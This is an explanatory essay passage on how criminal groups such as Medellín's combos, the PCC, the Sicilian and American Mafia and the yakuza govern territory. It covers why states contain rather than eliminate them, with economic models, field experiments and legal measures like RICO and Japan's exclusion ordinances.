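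Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) began in São Paulo's prisons and now governs poor neighborhoods outside them. Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis studied hundreds of documents seized from the group. The PCC gave members drugs on credit and used profits to pay for benefits to their families. It kept written records of debts and misconduct, and most of the punishments it recorded were nonviolent. Lessing and Willis argue that fair procedures and good records led people to accept the PCC's decisions, so that even a mild punishment carried the community's disapproval. The PCC may have described its justice too favorably in these documents, and it has also launched attacks that paralyzed whole cities. Still, the documents strongly suggest that the organization is not held together by terror alone.

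### What happened when the state moved closer

Several combo leaders gave Blattman and colleagues reasons to expect that more police and public services would increase gang rule. Police calls scare off drug buyers and can lead to arrests, seizures or demands for bribes. Officers have less reason to come to an orderly neighborhood, and the leaders believed that well-treated residents would not inform on them. On this account, a combo has more need to govern where the police are close and it has valuable drug sales to protect. If gangs governed because the state was absent, more police and public services should instead reduce gang rule.

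Blattman and colleagues tested this using a change in Medellín's internal borders. In 1987 the city reorganized itself into 16 districts, each with its own police station and offices for settling disputes. This left some blocks farther from their new headquarters than similar blocks across the border. Over the following decades, police per resident almost tripled and security spending grew nearly twentyfold, and blocks near a headquarters stood to gain more. Blattman and colleagues used the 2019 survey to compare pairs of blocks within 300 meters of 13 new borders.

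On blocks that the change had brought 400 meters closer to the state, the median difference, residents reported that the combo governed about 24 percent more. They also reported that the state governed about 11 percent more, though that increase could be due to chance. The combos responded most strongly in areas well placed for profitable drug markets and barely responded in the areas least suited to them.

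No one measured gang activity by block before 2019, so the comparison assumes that combos were equally present on both sides when the city drew the borders. Blattman and colleagues left out borders along rivers and other natural barriers, where the two sides might have differed from the start. They also repeated the test with imaginary borders and found no effect. The result is persuasive evidence that a long expansion of the state failed to crowd out gang rule in Medellín. The explanation based on drug profits is somewhat less certain, because there are no records of how often police entered each neighborhood.

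The same researchers also worked with the city on an experiment called Operación Convivencia. They paired 80 small neighborhoods with similar levels of state and combo activity and randomly chose one from each pair to have a full-time city liaison from April 2018 to December 2019. The 40 liaisons organized meetings, reported broken services and referred residents to mediators. Each covered about nine blocks, compared with 540 blocks per liaison elsewhere. A task force was also supposed to make city agencies respond faster. The experiment did not change policing.

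On average, the program had no detectable benefit for state governance, state legitimacy or crime. It didn't reduce gang rule either. In interviews with about 2,400 people, the combos' governance score was 0.009 higher in the treated neighborhoods, from a base of 0.35, with a standard error of 0.012. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 9 percent, so a large reduction in gang rule is very unlikely.

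The average combined different results in two groups of neighborhoods, a comparison the researchers had planned. Where the state was already relatively strong, trust in it rose, an index of reported crime fell by 28 percent, and emergency calls to the police fell by 41 percent. Where it was weak, residents rated its responsiveness about 8 percent lower than in similar neighborhoods without the program. The liaisons worked just as hard there but reported about twice as many broken promises by the city. In one case a liaison organized a meeting with officials who never came. The results for crime and police calls are exploratory, and each half of the sample has only 40 neighborhoods.

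The combos mostly ignored the program. Two kept liaisons out for the first two or three weeks, then let them in after learning what the job was. This fits the leaders' claim that they govern to keep the police away, since mediators don't threaten drug sales. 20 months may also be too short for a gang to react. The experiment is good evidence that civilian services won't bring a quick victory over the combos, but it does not test the effect of a police surge.

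Governing also can't be the whole reason that combos survive. Most of Medellín's poorer neighborhoods already had combos in the 1980s and 1990s, when these gangs generally didn't sell protection. They seem to have started governing on a large scale around the early 2000s, when the city's trafficking bosses turned to local drug sales. By then the combos had lasted for years, with younger members taking over from older ones.

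### Loyalty and fear

If keeping order made residents loyal to a gang, they would help shield it from the police. In Medellín, 46 percent of respondents agreed that their neighborhood would be better off without the combo, and combos that govern more tend to have more support. But that support may depend on something other than governing, such as how much trouble a combo's drug sales cause. In the border comparison, combos nearer the state governed more but did not gain legitimacy on average, and they lost legitimacy near profitable drug markets. Blattman and colleagues suggest that keeping order may offset only some of the resentment that drug sales cause.

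People seem to pay the fees partly by consent and partly out of fear. About half of respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay, while the others said the combo would only stop protecting them. Among businesses, 89 percent disapproved of the fees, but only 27 percent thought they were too high, compared with 54 percent for municipal taxes. Combos seem to avoid charging shopkeepers who might go to the police, and they take much more from outsiders such as bus companies and delivery drivers, usually without giving them anything in return.

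Extortion harms local economies beyond the payments themselves. *Organised Crime* (Tobón, Sviatschi and Cabra-Ruiz, 2025) reviews research showing that smaller Italian firms pay a larger share of their profits than big ones, which discourages new businesses. One estimate for northern Italy is that an affected firm loses 0.5 to 5 percent of its output. Another study cited in the review found that employment, the number of new firms and property prices rose after the Italian government dismissed city councils under mafia influence. If the Mafia's protection had been worth its price to most local businesses, losing it should have hurt them.

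Sicilians call protection money *pizzo*. In 2004 a group of young people in Palermo covered the city with stickers declaring that a people who pay it have no dignity. They later founded Addiopizzo, a movement that publicizes businesses that refuse to pay and asks consumers to shop there. Shopkeepers are safer when they refuse together. If the Mafia can punish only five shops a year, each shop faces a one-in-two risk when ten refuse, but a one-in-a-hundred risk when 500 do. Publicity also makes an attack more likely to bring in the police.

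Hundreds of Palermo businesses have joined, which suggests that many owners had paid out of fear or because everyone else did. The Mafia's lost income is harder to estimate, because owners chose whether to join, and those the Mafia could least easily hurt had the most reason to do so. The Brancaccio arrests of April 2026, which involved allegations of extortion, suggest that the practice continues in at least part of the city after two decades of organized refusal.

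Fear can still protect a gang by keeping residents silent, but order seems to help it mainly by giving the police less reason to come. A former prison gang leader told Blattman and colleagues that combos make non-interference deals with the regular patrol officers, and that serious disorder brings in officers outside the deal. Keeping order protects a gang only as long as the state leaves quiet neighborhoods alone.

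## The view that states choose to stop at containment

The view that states choose containment starts from cases where police hold back. Police who leave a quiet neighborhood alone may be following a sensible policy, collecting bribes, or both. Officials may hold back because of cost, personal gain, or fear, or because they would rather have criminals hide than fight.

### When more enforcement costs more than it saves

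In the fixed-inflow model, a group settles at *I* / *r* members, the yearly inflow divided by the removal rate. Let each member do harm worth *h* a year, and let a removal rate of *r* cost the state *cr* a year. The public then bears a yearly cost of

*hI* / *r* + *cr*

The harm falls as the state removes more members, and the enforcement bill grows. The total is lowest when *r* = √(*hI* / *c*), which leaves

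*N* = √(*cI* / *h*)

members. As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 recruits a year, harm of $1 million per member and a *c* of $25 billion, so that each percentage point of removal costs $250 million a year. The cheapest policy removes 20 percent of members a year and leaves 5,000.

| Removed each year | Members left | Harm | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
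| 20% | 5,000 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 40% | 2,500 | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 100% | 1,000 | $1 billion | $25 billion | $26 billion |

Raising the removal rate from 20 to 40 percent would spare the public $2.5 billion of harm but cost another $5 billion. In this model, extra policing is worth its cost only when the group has more than 5,000 members, so a government that weighs policing costs against harm will let the group stay at about that size. That size falls with the square root of the harm each member does, so each member would have to do four times as much harm before the state found it worthwhile to halve the group. Halving recruitment would shrink the group by only 29 percent, because the state would then save money by cutting its removal rate to about 14 percent.

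The formula probably underestimates the cost of high removal rates, since the last members are likely to be the hardest to find. A bigger problem is the assumption that recruits come from outside the group. In the model where every 100 members recruit 11 more, holding a group of 10,000 steady costs the public $12.75 billion a year at the same prices. A state that removed half the members each year would have fewer than ten left after 14 years, at a total cost of about $200 billion, and could then stop paying. Elimination becomes cheaper after about 16 years. In that case, containment is the better choice only for a government that doesn't plan that far ahead, and many governments face an election within five years.

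Tougher enforcement can also cause harm. *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa, 1997) models a mafia that taxes small criminals and ruins the business of some who refuse. Suppose it charges every dealer $10,000 a year and ruins a quarter of those who don't pay. Paying is worthwhile only for dealers who earn more than $40,000. If more policing cuts every dealer's income by a fifth, those who used to earn between $40,000 and $50,000 stop paying, and the mafia ruins a quarter of them.

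The mafia might then lower its fee or step up its attacks, so in the model, violence could rise or fall overall. If the mafia knew each dealer's income, it could set a fee that every dealer would pay, and Garoupa finds that the state should be tougher in that case. He also counts criminals' losses as losses to society. A government that ignored those losses would have less reason to hold back, unless the violence also hurt bystanders.

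### Officials who profit from criminal groups

Some officials stop at containment because the groups pay them. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) describes arrangements in which officials take a share of criminal profits and in return don't enforce the law, or enforce it only against a group's rivals. Mexico had such a system from the 1940s to the late 1980s, while the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) dominated every level of government. Traffickers paid the police and the Federal Security Directorate (DFS), a political police force. Officials also expected traffickers to inform on competitors and avoid violence that would cause trouble for the government.

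The payments could be very regular. *Bribes and Bullets* (Lessing, 2016) quotes US grand-jury testimony that police agencies watched workers weigh the marijuana from one large plantation at the warehouse, then collected $12 a pound for the federal police and $17 a pound for the state police.

An official who lives on such payments has a reason to keep criminal groups alive and to stop any one of them from taking over. Suppose closing down a trafficker would earn him a promotion worth $100,000. A lone trafficker can stay in business by paying slightly more than that, because the official has no one else to collect from. If there are two traffickers, and each would lose $5 million by closing, the official can threaten whichever one pays less, and the bids may rise far above $100,000. He should also turn down a large payment to destroy one of them, since the survivor could then pay him less.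 With too many groups, he would struggle to track what each one owed, and competition would reduce the profits he shares. He therefore does best with a few groups, none of them dominant.

Traffickers can bribe an official for less if they also threaten him. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models an official who weighs the bribe and the harm he would suffer for refusing it against the guilt and risk of punishment that come with corruption. If he would need $100,000 to accept the guilt and risk, but would give $60,000 to avoid the threatened harm, a bribe of $40,000 is enough. Groups that could not afford $100,000 can then buy officials, so corruption becomes more common.

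Threats also make public office less attractive to capable people. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army involved in the drug trade, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

Fear of this kind can explain why officials stop at containment, but it doesn't limit a group's growth. A group that gets better at frightening officials meets less resistance as it grows, so something else has to limit it.

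Politicians can also gain votes from a mafia. De Feo and De Luca (2017), in *Mafia in the ballot box*, studied Sicily's results in national elections from 1946 to 1992. They found that the Mafia gave significant support to the Christian Democrats, Italy's main governing party, when competition from the Communists grew stronger. They also found suggestive evidence that the Mafia gained advantages in the construction business in return. According to the theory in their 2013 draft, the strongest party will offer the most for Mafia votes, and the trade in votes grows as elections become more competitive. A party in this position needs a mafia strong enough to deliver votes, and would lose by eliminating it. However, these findings don't establish that the party held back the police.

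### Why a crackdown can lead traffickers to fight

A state may also hold back to influence how criminals behave. Most organized crime groups avoid attacking officials, because attacks bring reprisals, yet some cartels have fought police and soldiers for years. Lessing argues that a crackdown gives corrupt police more power to demand bribes, and that some traffickers use violence to push the bribes back down.

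In his model, a police officer demands a bribe without knowing exactly how much the trafficker has earned. If the trafficker refuses, she enforces the law and he loses a share of his profits. Suppose his profits are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the officer values her risk of punishment for taking a bribe at $100,000. If she can seize 40 percent of his profits, her best demand is $250,000. He pays if he has earned over $625,000, because refusing would then cost him more than the bribe. If a crackdown allows her to seize 80 percent, she demands $450,000.

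A trafficker who shoots back makes enforcement unpleasant for the officer too. If the officer would give up $200,000 to avoid a gunfight, her best demand falls by $100,000.

| | Police can seize 40% | Police can seize 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe demanded from a trafficker who hides | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Chance that he refuses and hides | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| Bribe demanded from a trafficker who fights | $150,000 | $350,000 |
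| Chance that he refuses and fights | 37.5% | 43.8% |

The crackdown makes refusals less common among traffickers who hide and more common among those who fight. Fighting increases in this example because the officer fears bullets more than she fears punishment for corruption. In a police force where officers feared punishment more, the same crackdown would reduce fighting.

Lessing then lets traffickers decide whether to arm themselves. When police can seize very little, guns cost more than they save in bribes, but after a crackdown guns may be worth buying. Extreme repression can deter traffickers from fighting, though few states have the money or legal freedom to go that far. The alternative is conditional repression, using full force against traffickers who attack officials and less against those who don't. In the model, a large enough difference in treatment always makes hiding a better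 choice than fighting, whatever the overall level of force.

Conditional repression limits violence against the state, but it lets groups that stay within the limit go on selling drugs. Traffickers do better under it than when the state treats every group equally harshly, and corrupt police lose bribes. A government that adopts it can therefore expect resistance from its own officers and accusations that it tolerates the drug trade. The policy may also come too late for some groups. A cartel that has already killed police officers gains nothing by hiding if the state will keep pursuing it for those killings.

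### Conditional repression in Rio de Janeiro

Rio de Janeiro provides the best evidence that the policy can work. For decades police raided the city's favelas, or slums, with little regard for whether traffickers resisted, and in 2007 they killed a record 1,330 civilians in armed confrontations. In 2008 the state government began a program called Pacification. The government announced in advance which favelas it would occupy, so that traffickers could flee or put away their guns, and its new police units put reducing violence ahead of making drug arrests.

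In November 2010, 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, a group of favelas where about 1,000 traffickers had gathered. Journalists, activists and even some commanders had expected a bloodbath, but the operation lasted a few hours and three people died. Under Pacification, violence between traffickers and the state fell by 68 percent, to its lowest level in a decade. Residents of occupied favelas said the guns were gone but the traffickers were still there.

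A force of 2,700 might have persuaded 1,000 traffickers to leave without any promise of leniency, so we can't use Alemão to separate the effect of conditional repression from that of overwhelming force. An earlier, smaller program provides better evidence. From 2001, police in a handful of favelas left traffickers alone if they didn't carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. After a hard-liner took command in 2003, police violence rose and the traffickers returned to confrontation. Some traffickers in the larger favelas under Pacification also began fighting again from 2013. By then, Lessing notes, the state had occupied more favelas than it could supply with trained officers.

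### The murder of Enrique Camarena

In February 1985 traffickers in Guadalajara, Mexico, kidnapped, tortured and killed Enrique Camarena, an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The United States pressed the Mexican government hard, and for a time US customs officers searched vehicles so thoroughly that traffic at the border almost stopped. Within about two months police had arrested two leaders of the Guadalajara cartel, Rafael Caro Quintero and Ernesto Fonseca Carrillo. Mexico closed the DFS the same year. The cartel's most powerful leader, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, stayed free until 1989, when police arrested him. Lessing notes that he neither resisted nor took revenge.

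This looks like conditional repression. Traffickers who had worked for years under official protection lost it after they killed a US agent. Cartels have very rarely killed US agents in Mexico since then, whereas their attacks on Mexican soldiers became routine after 2006. This pattern also fits, if killing an American would bring a much heavier response. But killings of US agents were rare before 1985 too, and US agents in Mexico are few and seldom raid traffickers themselves. The case is therefore at most suggestive evidence of deterrence.

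The reaction did not shrink the drug trade, and much more cocaine moved through Mexico in the 1990s. The reaction may even have weakened the state's control over traffickers. The DFS had taken their money but also punished those who broke the rules. Lessing treats its closure as an early sign that the PRI's arrangement was ending.

### Cosa Nostra's bombs and its retreat

In January 1992 Italy's supreme court upheld most of the convictions from a mass trial of Sicilian mafiosi. Cosa Nostra responded with a series of murders. In March its gunmen killed Salvo Lima, a Christian Democrat whom Mafia defectors described as Cosa Nostra's link to the national party. In May a bomb under a motorway killed Giovanni Falcone, one of the magistrates who had prepared the case, along with his wife and three police officers. In July a car bomb killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino and five officers.

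The government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily and put jailed bosses in much stricter isolation. In January 1993, police captured the top boss, Salvatore Riina. The bombings continued that year, killing ten people in Florence and Milan and damaging churches in Rome.

Cosa Nostra continued its attacks after the state's heavy response in 1992, which suggests that fear of reprisals did not govern its decisions. Lessing distinguishes violence that lowers the price of bribes from "violent lobbying," which pressures political leaders to change the law, as Pablo Escobar's bombings did over extradition. A group trying to change the law may endure severe repression for a while if it expects the government to give in. Cosa Nostra's campaign fits this description fairly well, because the group wanted relief from the convictions and the new prison rules.

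The government kept the strict prison regime, and the bombings ended. Bernardo Provenzano, who then led the organization until his arrest in 2006, avoided murders of officials and other violence that would attract attention, but extortion continued. Concealment made sense if the bosses had learned that attacking the state brought far more repression than collecting *pizzo* did.

The police had also jailed Riina and other men who favored the bombings, so new leadership may partly explain the change in strategy. Prosecutors later alleged that officials had negotiated with the Mafia to end the attacks, but in 2023 the supreme court acquitted the police officers accused of it. The long quiet since the attacks ended is somewhat better evidence of deterrence than the events of 1993, because later leaders could have resumed the bombings and have not.

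### When nobody decides for the whole state

For a state to choose containment, someone must be able to make that choice for it. In practice, presidents, governors, mayors, prosecutors and rival police forces all make their own decisions, and few of them can commit the others to a promise.

Mexico's old bargain with traffickers depended on one party's control of the whole system. Snyder and Durán Martínez date its decline from the late 1980s. In 1989 an opposition party won the governorship of Baja California, and more states followed, so traffickers increasingly had to deal with officials of different parties. Mass firings and frequent transfers also shortened officials' time in their posts. An official who expects to move next year gains more by extorting what he can now than by honoring a long-term deal.

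A 1996 reform divided federal prosecutions among three offices, each covering a scattered set of states, and traffickers found it much harder to know whom to bribe. The Gulf Cartel created its first paramilitary group the following year.

Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley found a similar pattern from 1995 to 2006, when murders between cartels increased as opposition parties won governorships. New governors replaced police commanders and prosecutors who had protected traffickers, and the cartels built private militias to defend themselves. Snyder and Durán Martínez had no reliable count of drug killings for the 1990s, and Mexico's overall homicide rate fell in that decade. If ending the bargain raised violence at first, the increase was too small or too local to show up in the national rate.

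Even honest local governments can end up with a level of enforcement that none of them would choose for the country. *Strategic crackdown on organized crime by local governments* (Yahagi and Cato, 2023) models two regions, each with its own government and criminal group. If the groups help each other, a crackdown on one also weakens the other, so each government is tempted to leave the work to its neighbor. For example, a crackdown might cost the government that carries it out $10 million and prevent $7 million of harm in each region. Neither government would pay for one alone, though each would come out $4 million ahead if both did.

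If the groups are rivals, a crackdown on one lets the other expand. Suppose each crackdown costs $10 million, prevents $12 million of harm at home and causes $7 million of harm next door. Both governments will crack down, because each gains $2 million by doing so, but each also loses $7 million from the other's crackdown and ends up $5 million worse off than if neither had acted. So without coordination, local governments do too much against groups that compete with each other and too little against groups that cooperate.

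The Mexican research that Yahagi and Cato cite mostly concerns rivalry between trafficking groups. Melissa Dell found that traffickers tried to seize territory after crackdowns had weakened the group that held it. Ruben Durante and Emilio Gutiérrez used close elections to argue that coordination between municipalities can reduce drug violence. Viridiana Rios found that traffickers were less likely to fight where one party governed a municipality at every level, which could reflect either better policing or the kind of corrupt arrangement that the PRI once ran nationally.

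After 2006, President Calderón deliberately pursued all cartels without distinction, whether or not they were violent, partly because critics had accused the government of favoring the Sinaloa Cartel. The state was also divided. His officials assigned the most wanted leaders to the army, the navy, the federal police and other agencies, which then competed for captures. A cartel could not expect to reduce the pressure by avoiding violence, and killings between cartels and the state rose tenfold during his term.

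Toward the end of that term, the government seems to have made an exception for the Zetas, then the most brazen cartel. It concentrated forces on them from 2011, although it denied doing so. In May 2012, a captured Zeta leader testified that he had told his men in Veracruz to lie low and avoid clashes during a federal operation. Lessing reads this as a move toward hiding, which would mean that even a divided state can deter a group when enough of its agencies agree on the target. But the testimony covers only one operation in Veracruz, and the Zetas were losing leaders at the time, so they may have been too weak to fight.

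## The view that the right laws can destroy a criminal organization

The American Mafia lost most of its power after about 1980, and Japan's crime syndicates, the yakuza, have lost more than three-quarters of their members since 2010. According to the fourth view, these two cases show that states only contain organized crime because they use the wrong methods. For decades, police in both countries arrested gangsters for individual crimes, and the groups replaced them. The groups began to collapse when governments also attacked the organizations themselves and their sources of income. This view is only about destroying organizations, since other people may commit the same crimes after a group has died out.

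### How RICO works

Mafia bosses gave orders through intermediaries, so prosecutors could rarely connect them to a particular crime. In 1970, Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which made it a crime to run an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering, or to conspire with others to do so.

An enterprise can be a company, a union or a group of people with no legal existence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so a Mafia family qualifies. *18 U.S.C. § 1961 Definitions* (2023) defines racketeering as any crime on a long list that includes murder, robbery, bribery, extortion, illegal gambling and drug dealing. A pattern requires at least two of these crimes within ten years, not counting time in prison. If a man commits extortion in 2005, spends six years in prison and does it again in 2018, only seven of the 13 years count, so the second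 crime falls within the limit. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, advises trial judges that two crimes may not be enough. The Supreme Court has held that the crimes must also be related and must amount to continuing criminal activity or threaten it.

Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if one of the underlying crimes is punishable by life. The government can also take a convicted person's illegal profits and his interest in the enterprise. For example, a mafioso who bought a trucking company with extortion money can lose the company.

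Prosecutors barely used the law at first. Selwyn Raab, a former *New York Times* reporter, told Ser that prosecutors and the FBI took a long time to understand it and "were afraid to use it." The FBI had also only recently acquired other tools it needed. The legal scholar James B. Jacobs pointed out in an interview with Woodiwiss that J. Edgar Hoover's FBI had worked for decades without legal authority for wiretaps or a witness protection program. The law had little effect for ten years and then became very effective, which is some evidence that the skill and will to use it matter as much as its wording.

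### The Commission trial

*Busting the Mob*, by Jacobs and his coauthors, describes five landmark cases against the American Mafia. In one, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged the bosses of New York's five families in 1985 with running the Commission, a council that settled disputes among the families and approved the murder of bosses. The prosecutors treated the Commission as the criminal enterprise, so they could try leaders of rival families together.

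Part of the case concerned concrete. The Commission decided which companies could pour it on large construction jobs in New York, and the chosen company paid 2 percent of the contract price. A company that refused could expect trouble from the concrete workers' union, whose president, Ralph Scopo, belonged to the Colombo family. The other charges included loan-sharking and the 1979 murder of Carmine Galante, the head of the Bonanno family.

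Two of the five bosses were not among the defendants when the trial began in September 1986. John Gotti had arranged the murder of the Gambino boss, Paul Castellano, and taken over the family, and prosecutors were trying the Bonanno boss separately. The jury heard testimony from insiders and recordings from hidden microphones in a car, a social club and private homes. The defense lawyers conceded that the Mafia and its Commission existed but denied that their clients had committed the crimes. In November the jury convicted all eight defendants. Seven received 100 years in prison, and the eighth, Anthony Indelicato, received 40.

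Indelicato had taken part in a single shooting that killed Galante and two other men, and his appeal raised the question of whether that could count as a pattern. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. It reasoned that murders committed almost at the same moment could form a pattern if they served an organization whose criminal business was ongoing.

The trial did not end any of the families, because they appointed new bosses. But the government kept prosecuting leaders, and by the time it convicted Gotti in 1992, it had also convicted leaders of the families in Cleveland, Kansas City, Boston and Philadelphia. Being a boss became much less attractive once it was likely to end in a life sentence.

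### Unions and markets under court supervision

Prison sentences would have achieved less if the families had kept their hold on unions, because a new boss could have collected the same payments. RICO also lets the government bring civil suits, where it has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, instead of proving them beyond reasonable doubt. The judge in a civil suit can't send anyone to prison but can remove union officials, ban them from the union and appoint an outsider to run it.

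The government first did this to Teamsters Local 560, a truck drivers' union in New Jersey that had been under the Genovese family's influence for decades. It sued in 1982 and won, and a court-appointed trustee took charge in 1986. In 1988, members elected a slate with ties to the previous leaders. Many members were satisfied with their jobs and benefits, or saw the trustee as an intruder. The trusteeship lasted until 1999.

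In 1988 the government sued the Teamsters' national leadership, which settled the next year. The settlement let members vote directly for the union's top officers and let court-appointed officials investigate and expel corrupt ones. Federal supervision continued in some form for three decades. In all, about 20 unions came under court supervision through such suits.

New York City took a similar approach at the Fulton Fish Market, where Genovese associates controlled the unloading of trucks and decided who could park. NYU Law's *The Consigliere of Mafia Prosecutions* describes Jacobs's exasperation that officials, through complicity or indifference, had let the Mafia keep its hold on such businesses for so long. From 1995, the city required companies at the market to get licenses, denied licenses to those with Mafia ties, and brought in a new firm to unload the fish.

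These measures target recruitment as well as existing members. A family with no union jobs to hand out and no market to tax has less to offer a young man in return for the risk of prison. Earlier sweeps of gangsters had left the families with both.

### Other reasons the American Mafia declined

A federal estimate from the 1960s put the Mafia's initiated members at about 5,000. By the 2000s the estimate was about 1,100, with roughly four-fifths in the New York area. These numbers exclude the much larger group of associates and may be based on different methods, but few experts doubt that the decline was large. As early as 1995, the economist Peter Reuter called the Mafia "almost extinguished" as a major criminal force. *The decline of the American Mafia* (Reuter, 1995) attributes part of the decline to the Mafia's own conservatism and the rest to the federal government.

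*The rise and fall of organized crime in the United States* (Jacobs, 2020) notes that enforcement coincided with major social and political changes. The party machines that once ran many American cities, and could tell the local police to leave a gambling hall alone, had mostly disappeared. State lotteries offered a legal alternative to the numbers game, an illegal lottery that had earned the families steady money. Italian Americans had moved out of the neighborhoods where the families recruited, and their sons had better careers open to them.

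The timing suggests that enforcement was the main cause. Jacobs dates the peak of the families' power to the 1970s and 1980s, but the political machines and the old neighborhoods had been declining since long before then. If those changes had been enough to destroy the Mafia, it should have been weaker by 1980. They could still explain why it didn't recover from the prosecutions. Gotti's generation had fewer recruits and fewer allies in city hall than Castellano's had when it was young, so the same number of convictions did more damage.

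Jacobs and Gouldin (1999), in *Cosa Nostra*, present the American campaign as a model for fighting sophisticated organized crime. Italy's experience casts doubt on whether the model would work everywhere. Italian law goes further than RICO by making mafia membership itself a crime. Prosecutors have used this law often, but the Sicilian Mafia, though weaker, is still active. The American families were a minority within one immigrant community, in cities they had never governed, and they had little power over the federal officers who pursued them.

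### The poker indictment of October 2025

In October 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 31 people over rigged poker games. According to *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, altered shuffling machines read the cards and sent the result to an accomplice outside the room, who told a player at the table which hand would win. Well-known basketball figures drew in rich victims, who lost at least $7 million from 2019 onward. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

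The prosecutors say that members of the Bonanno, Gambino and Genovese families backed the games and took a share of the money. The families already controlled two illegal poker games in Manhattan, whose organizers had to pay them whether or not the cards were rigged. Some defendants allegedly used threats and beatings to collect debts. If the charges are true, the families were still selling protection to gamblers and helping them collect debts, as Reuter had found decades earlier.

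Neumeister (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, saw the case as a sign of the Mafia's persistence and adaptability. Bloomberg's *NYC's Mafia Clans Profit From the Once Unthinkable* (2025) reports that officials called the alliance between families unprecedented. It also includes the Lucchese family, while prosecutors named only three others. But four families had cooperated on a much larger scale in the 1980s, when they shared the concrete payments and could take a cut of the construction of Manhattan's skyscrapers. The $7 million that players lost over several years was split among three families and the men who ran the games, which suggests a much poorer organization, unless the games were a small part of what the families earned.

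So the American organization shrank greatly and disappeared from many cities, but it survives in New York. The families' income and the number and ages of the men they initiate each year would be better evidence of whether they are still shrinking than an occasional indictment, since a family that no longer recruits can go on committing crimes until its last members retire.

It's also unclear whether the gains would last without supervision. A joint commission of New York and New Jersey screened dockworkers on the New Jersey side of the Port of New York for Mafia ties from the 1950s until 2023, when New Jersey withdrew. If the Mafia's influence grows there but not on the New York side, supervision was only containing it.

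### Japan's laws against the yakuza

Japan, by contrast, does not make it a crime to form or join a yakuza syndicate, and the groups long had marked offices and business cards. A law passed in 1991 and in force since 1992 allows the authorities to designate syndicates and lets police quickly order their members to stop using the syndicate's name to make demands. Police don't have to prove extortion first, and a member who disobeys the order commits a crime. In 2025 police in Nagano prefecture issued one such order to a gang officer who had demanded protection money from a restaurant and another to a gang officer who had pressured someone to join, according to Nagano Prefectural Police's *暴力団の現状と対策* (2026).

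The exclusion ordinances target the syndicates' customers and business partners by forbidding businesses and ordinary citizens to give a syndicate any benefit. All 47 of Japan's prefectures had one in force by October 2011, when the last two, Tokyo's and Okinawa's, took effect. Under Tokyo's ordinance, a firm that pays a gang first receives a warning. If it continues, the authorities can publish its name, and it may then lose its bank loans and customers. Businesses also added contract clauses requiring customers to declare that they aren't gangsters, so a yakuza who signs one commits fraud. Nagano's police have arrested a gang leader for hiding his membership to play golf, and others for hiding theirs to buy a pension policy.

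The investigative journalist Atsushi Mizoguchi, quoted by Japan Today, doubted that the ordinances would eradicate the gangs, because the laws penalized citizens instead of gangsters. The ordinances were designed to penalize citizens so that a shopkeeper who fears the yakuza can say that paying would ruin his business. Every other shopkeeper on the street has the same excuse. Addiopizzo tried to organize this kind of joint refusal among volunteers in Palermo, whereas Japan's ordinances require it.

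### What the membership counts show

Japan's National Police Agency counts both full members and associates of organized crime gangs. The total peaked at 184,100 in 1963, according to the Tokyo Reporter. By the end of 2025 it had fallen to 17,600, including 9,400 full members, according to Nippon.com's *As Japan’s Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*.

| Year | Members and associates | Average yearly change since the row above |
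|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 184,100 | |
| 1992 | just over 90,000 | −2.4% |
| 2004 | 87,000 | −0.3% |
| 2010 | 78,600 | −1.7% |
| 2019 | 28,200 | −10.8% |
| 2025 | 17,600 | −7.6% |

More than half of the fall in yakuza membership since 1963 came before the first of these laws took effect in 1992, so the yakuza can also shrink for other reasons. Membership hardly changed over the next 12 years and began to fall rapidly only around the time of the exclusion ordinances. If the laws did reduce membership, cutting off the yakuza's business did far more than the stop orders.

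Arrests don't seem to account for the fall in yakuza numbers. Police made 22,495 yakuza arrests in 2014, according to Taipei Times (2024), and 7,335 in 2025. In both years that was about 42 arrests for every 100 people on the year-end count, so the risk of arrest for those who stayed was about the same while other men left or didn't join. The 2021 edition of *White Paper of the Police*, the police agency's annual report, attributes the decline to members leaving as it became harder to make money.

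Interviews with 11 former yakuza in *No Way Out* support this. The men most often mentioned the birth of a child, fear of prison, or a boss's departure that gave them a chance to leave. The syndicates had also stopped enforcing the traditional penalties for quitting. But the researcher concluded that the basic cause of the decline since the ordinances was that making a living had become harder. Eleven men from western Japan are not a representative sample, and those who had gone underground would have been less likely to talk.

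Prefectures adopted the ordinances at different times, so researchers can compare them. If membership fell by 12 percent in a prefecture with an ordinance and by 5 percent in a similar one still without one, the difference of 7 percentage points estimates the ordinance's effect, because causes that affected both places equally, such as an aging population, cancel out. Hoshino and Kamada used this kind of variation in *Third-Party Policing Approaches against Organized Crime* and found evidence that the ordinances reduced the size of the syndicates. But all the prefectures had ordinances within a couple of years, so the comparison can identify the early effects much better than it can identify how much the ordinances contributed to the decline over the following decade.

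The police count may also miss people. The Star's *Yakuza forces hit new low, police data shows* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the police compile the count, and a yakuza who wants a bank account has good reason to pretend he has quit. But the count has fallen by 61,000 since 2010. Even if a third of that drop were men who secretly stayed, the syndicates would have fewer than 38,000 members, less than half as many as in 2010.

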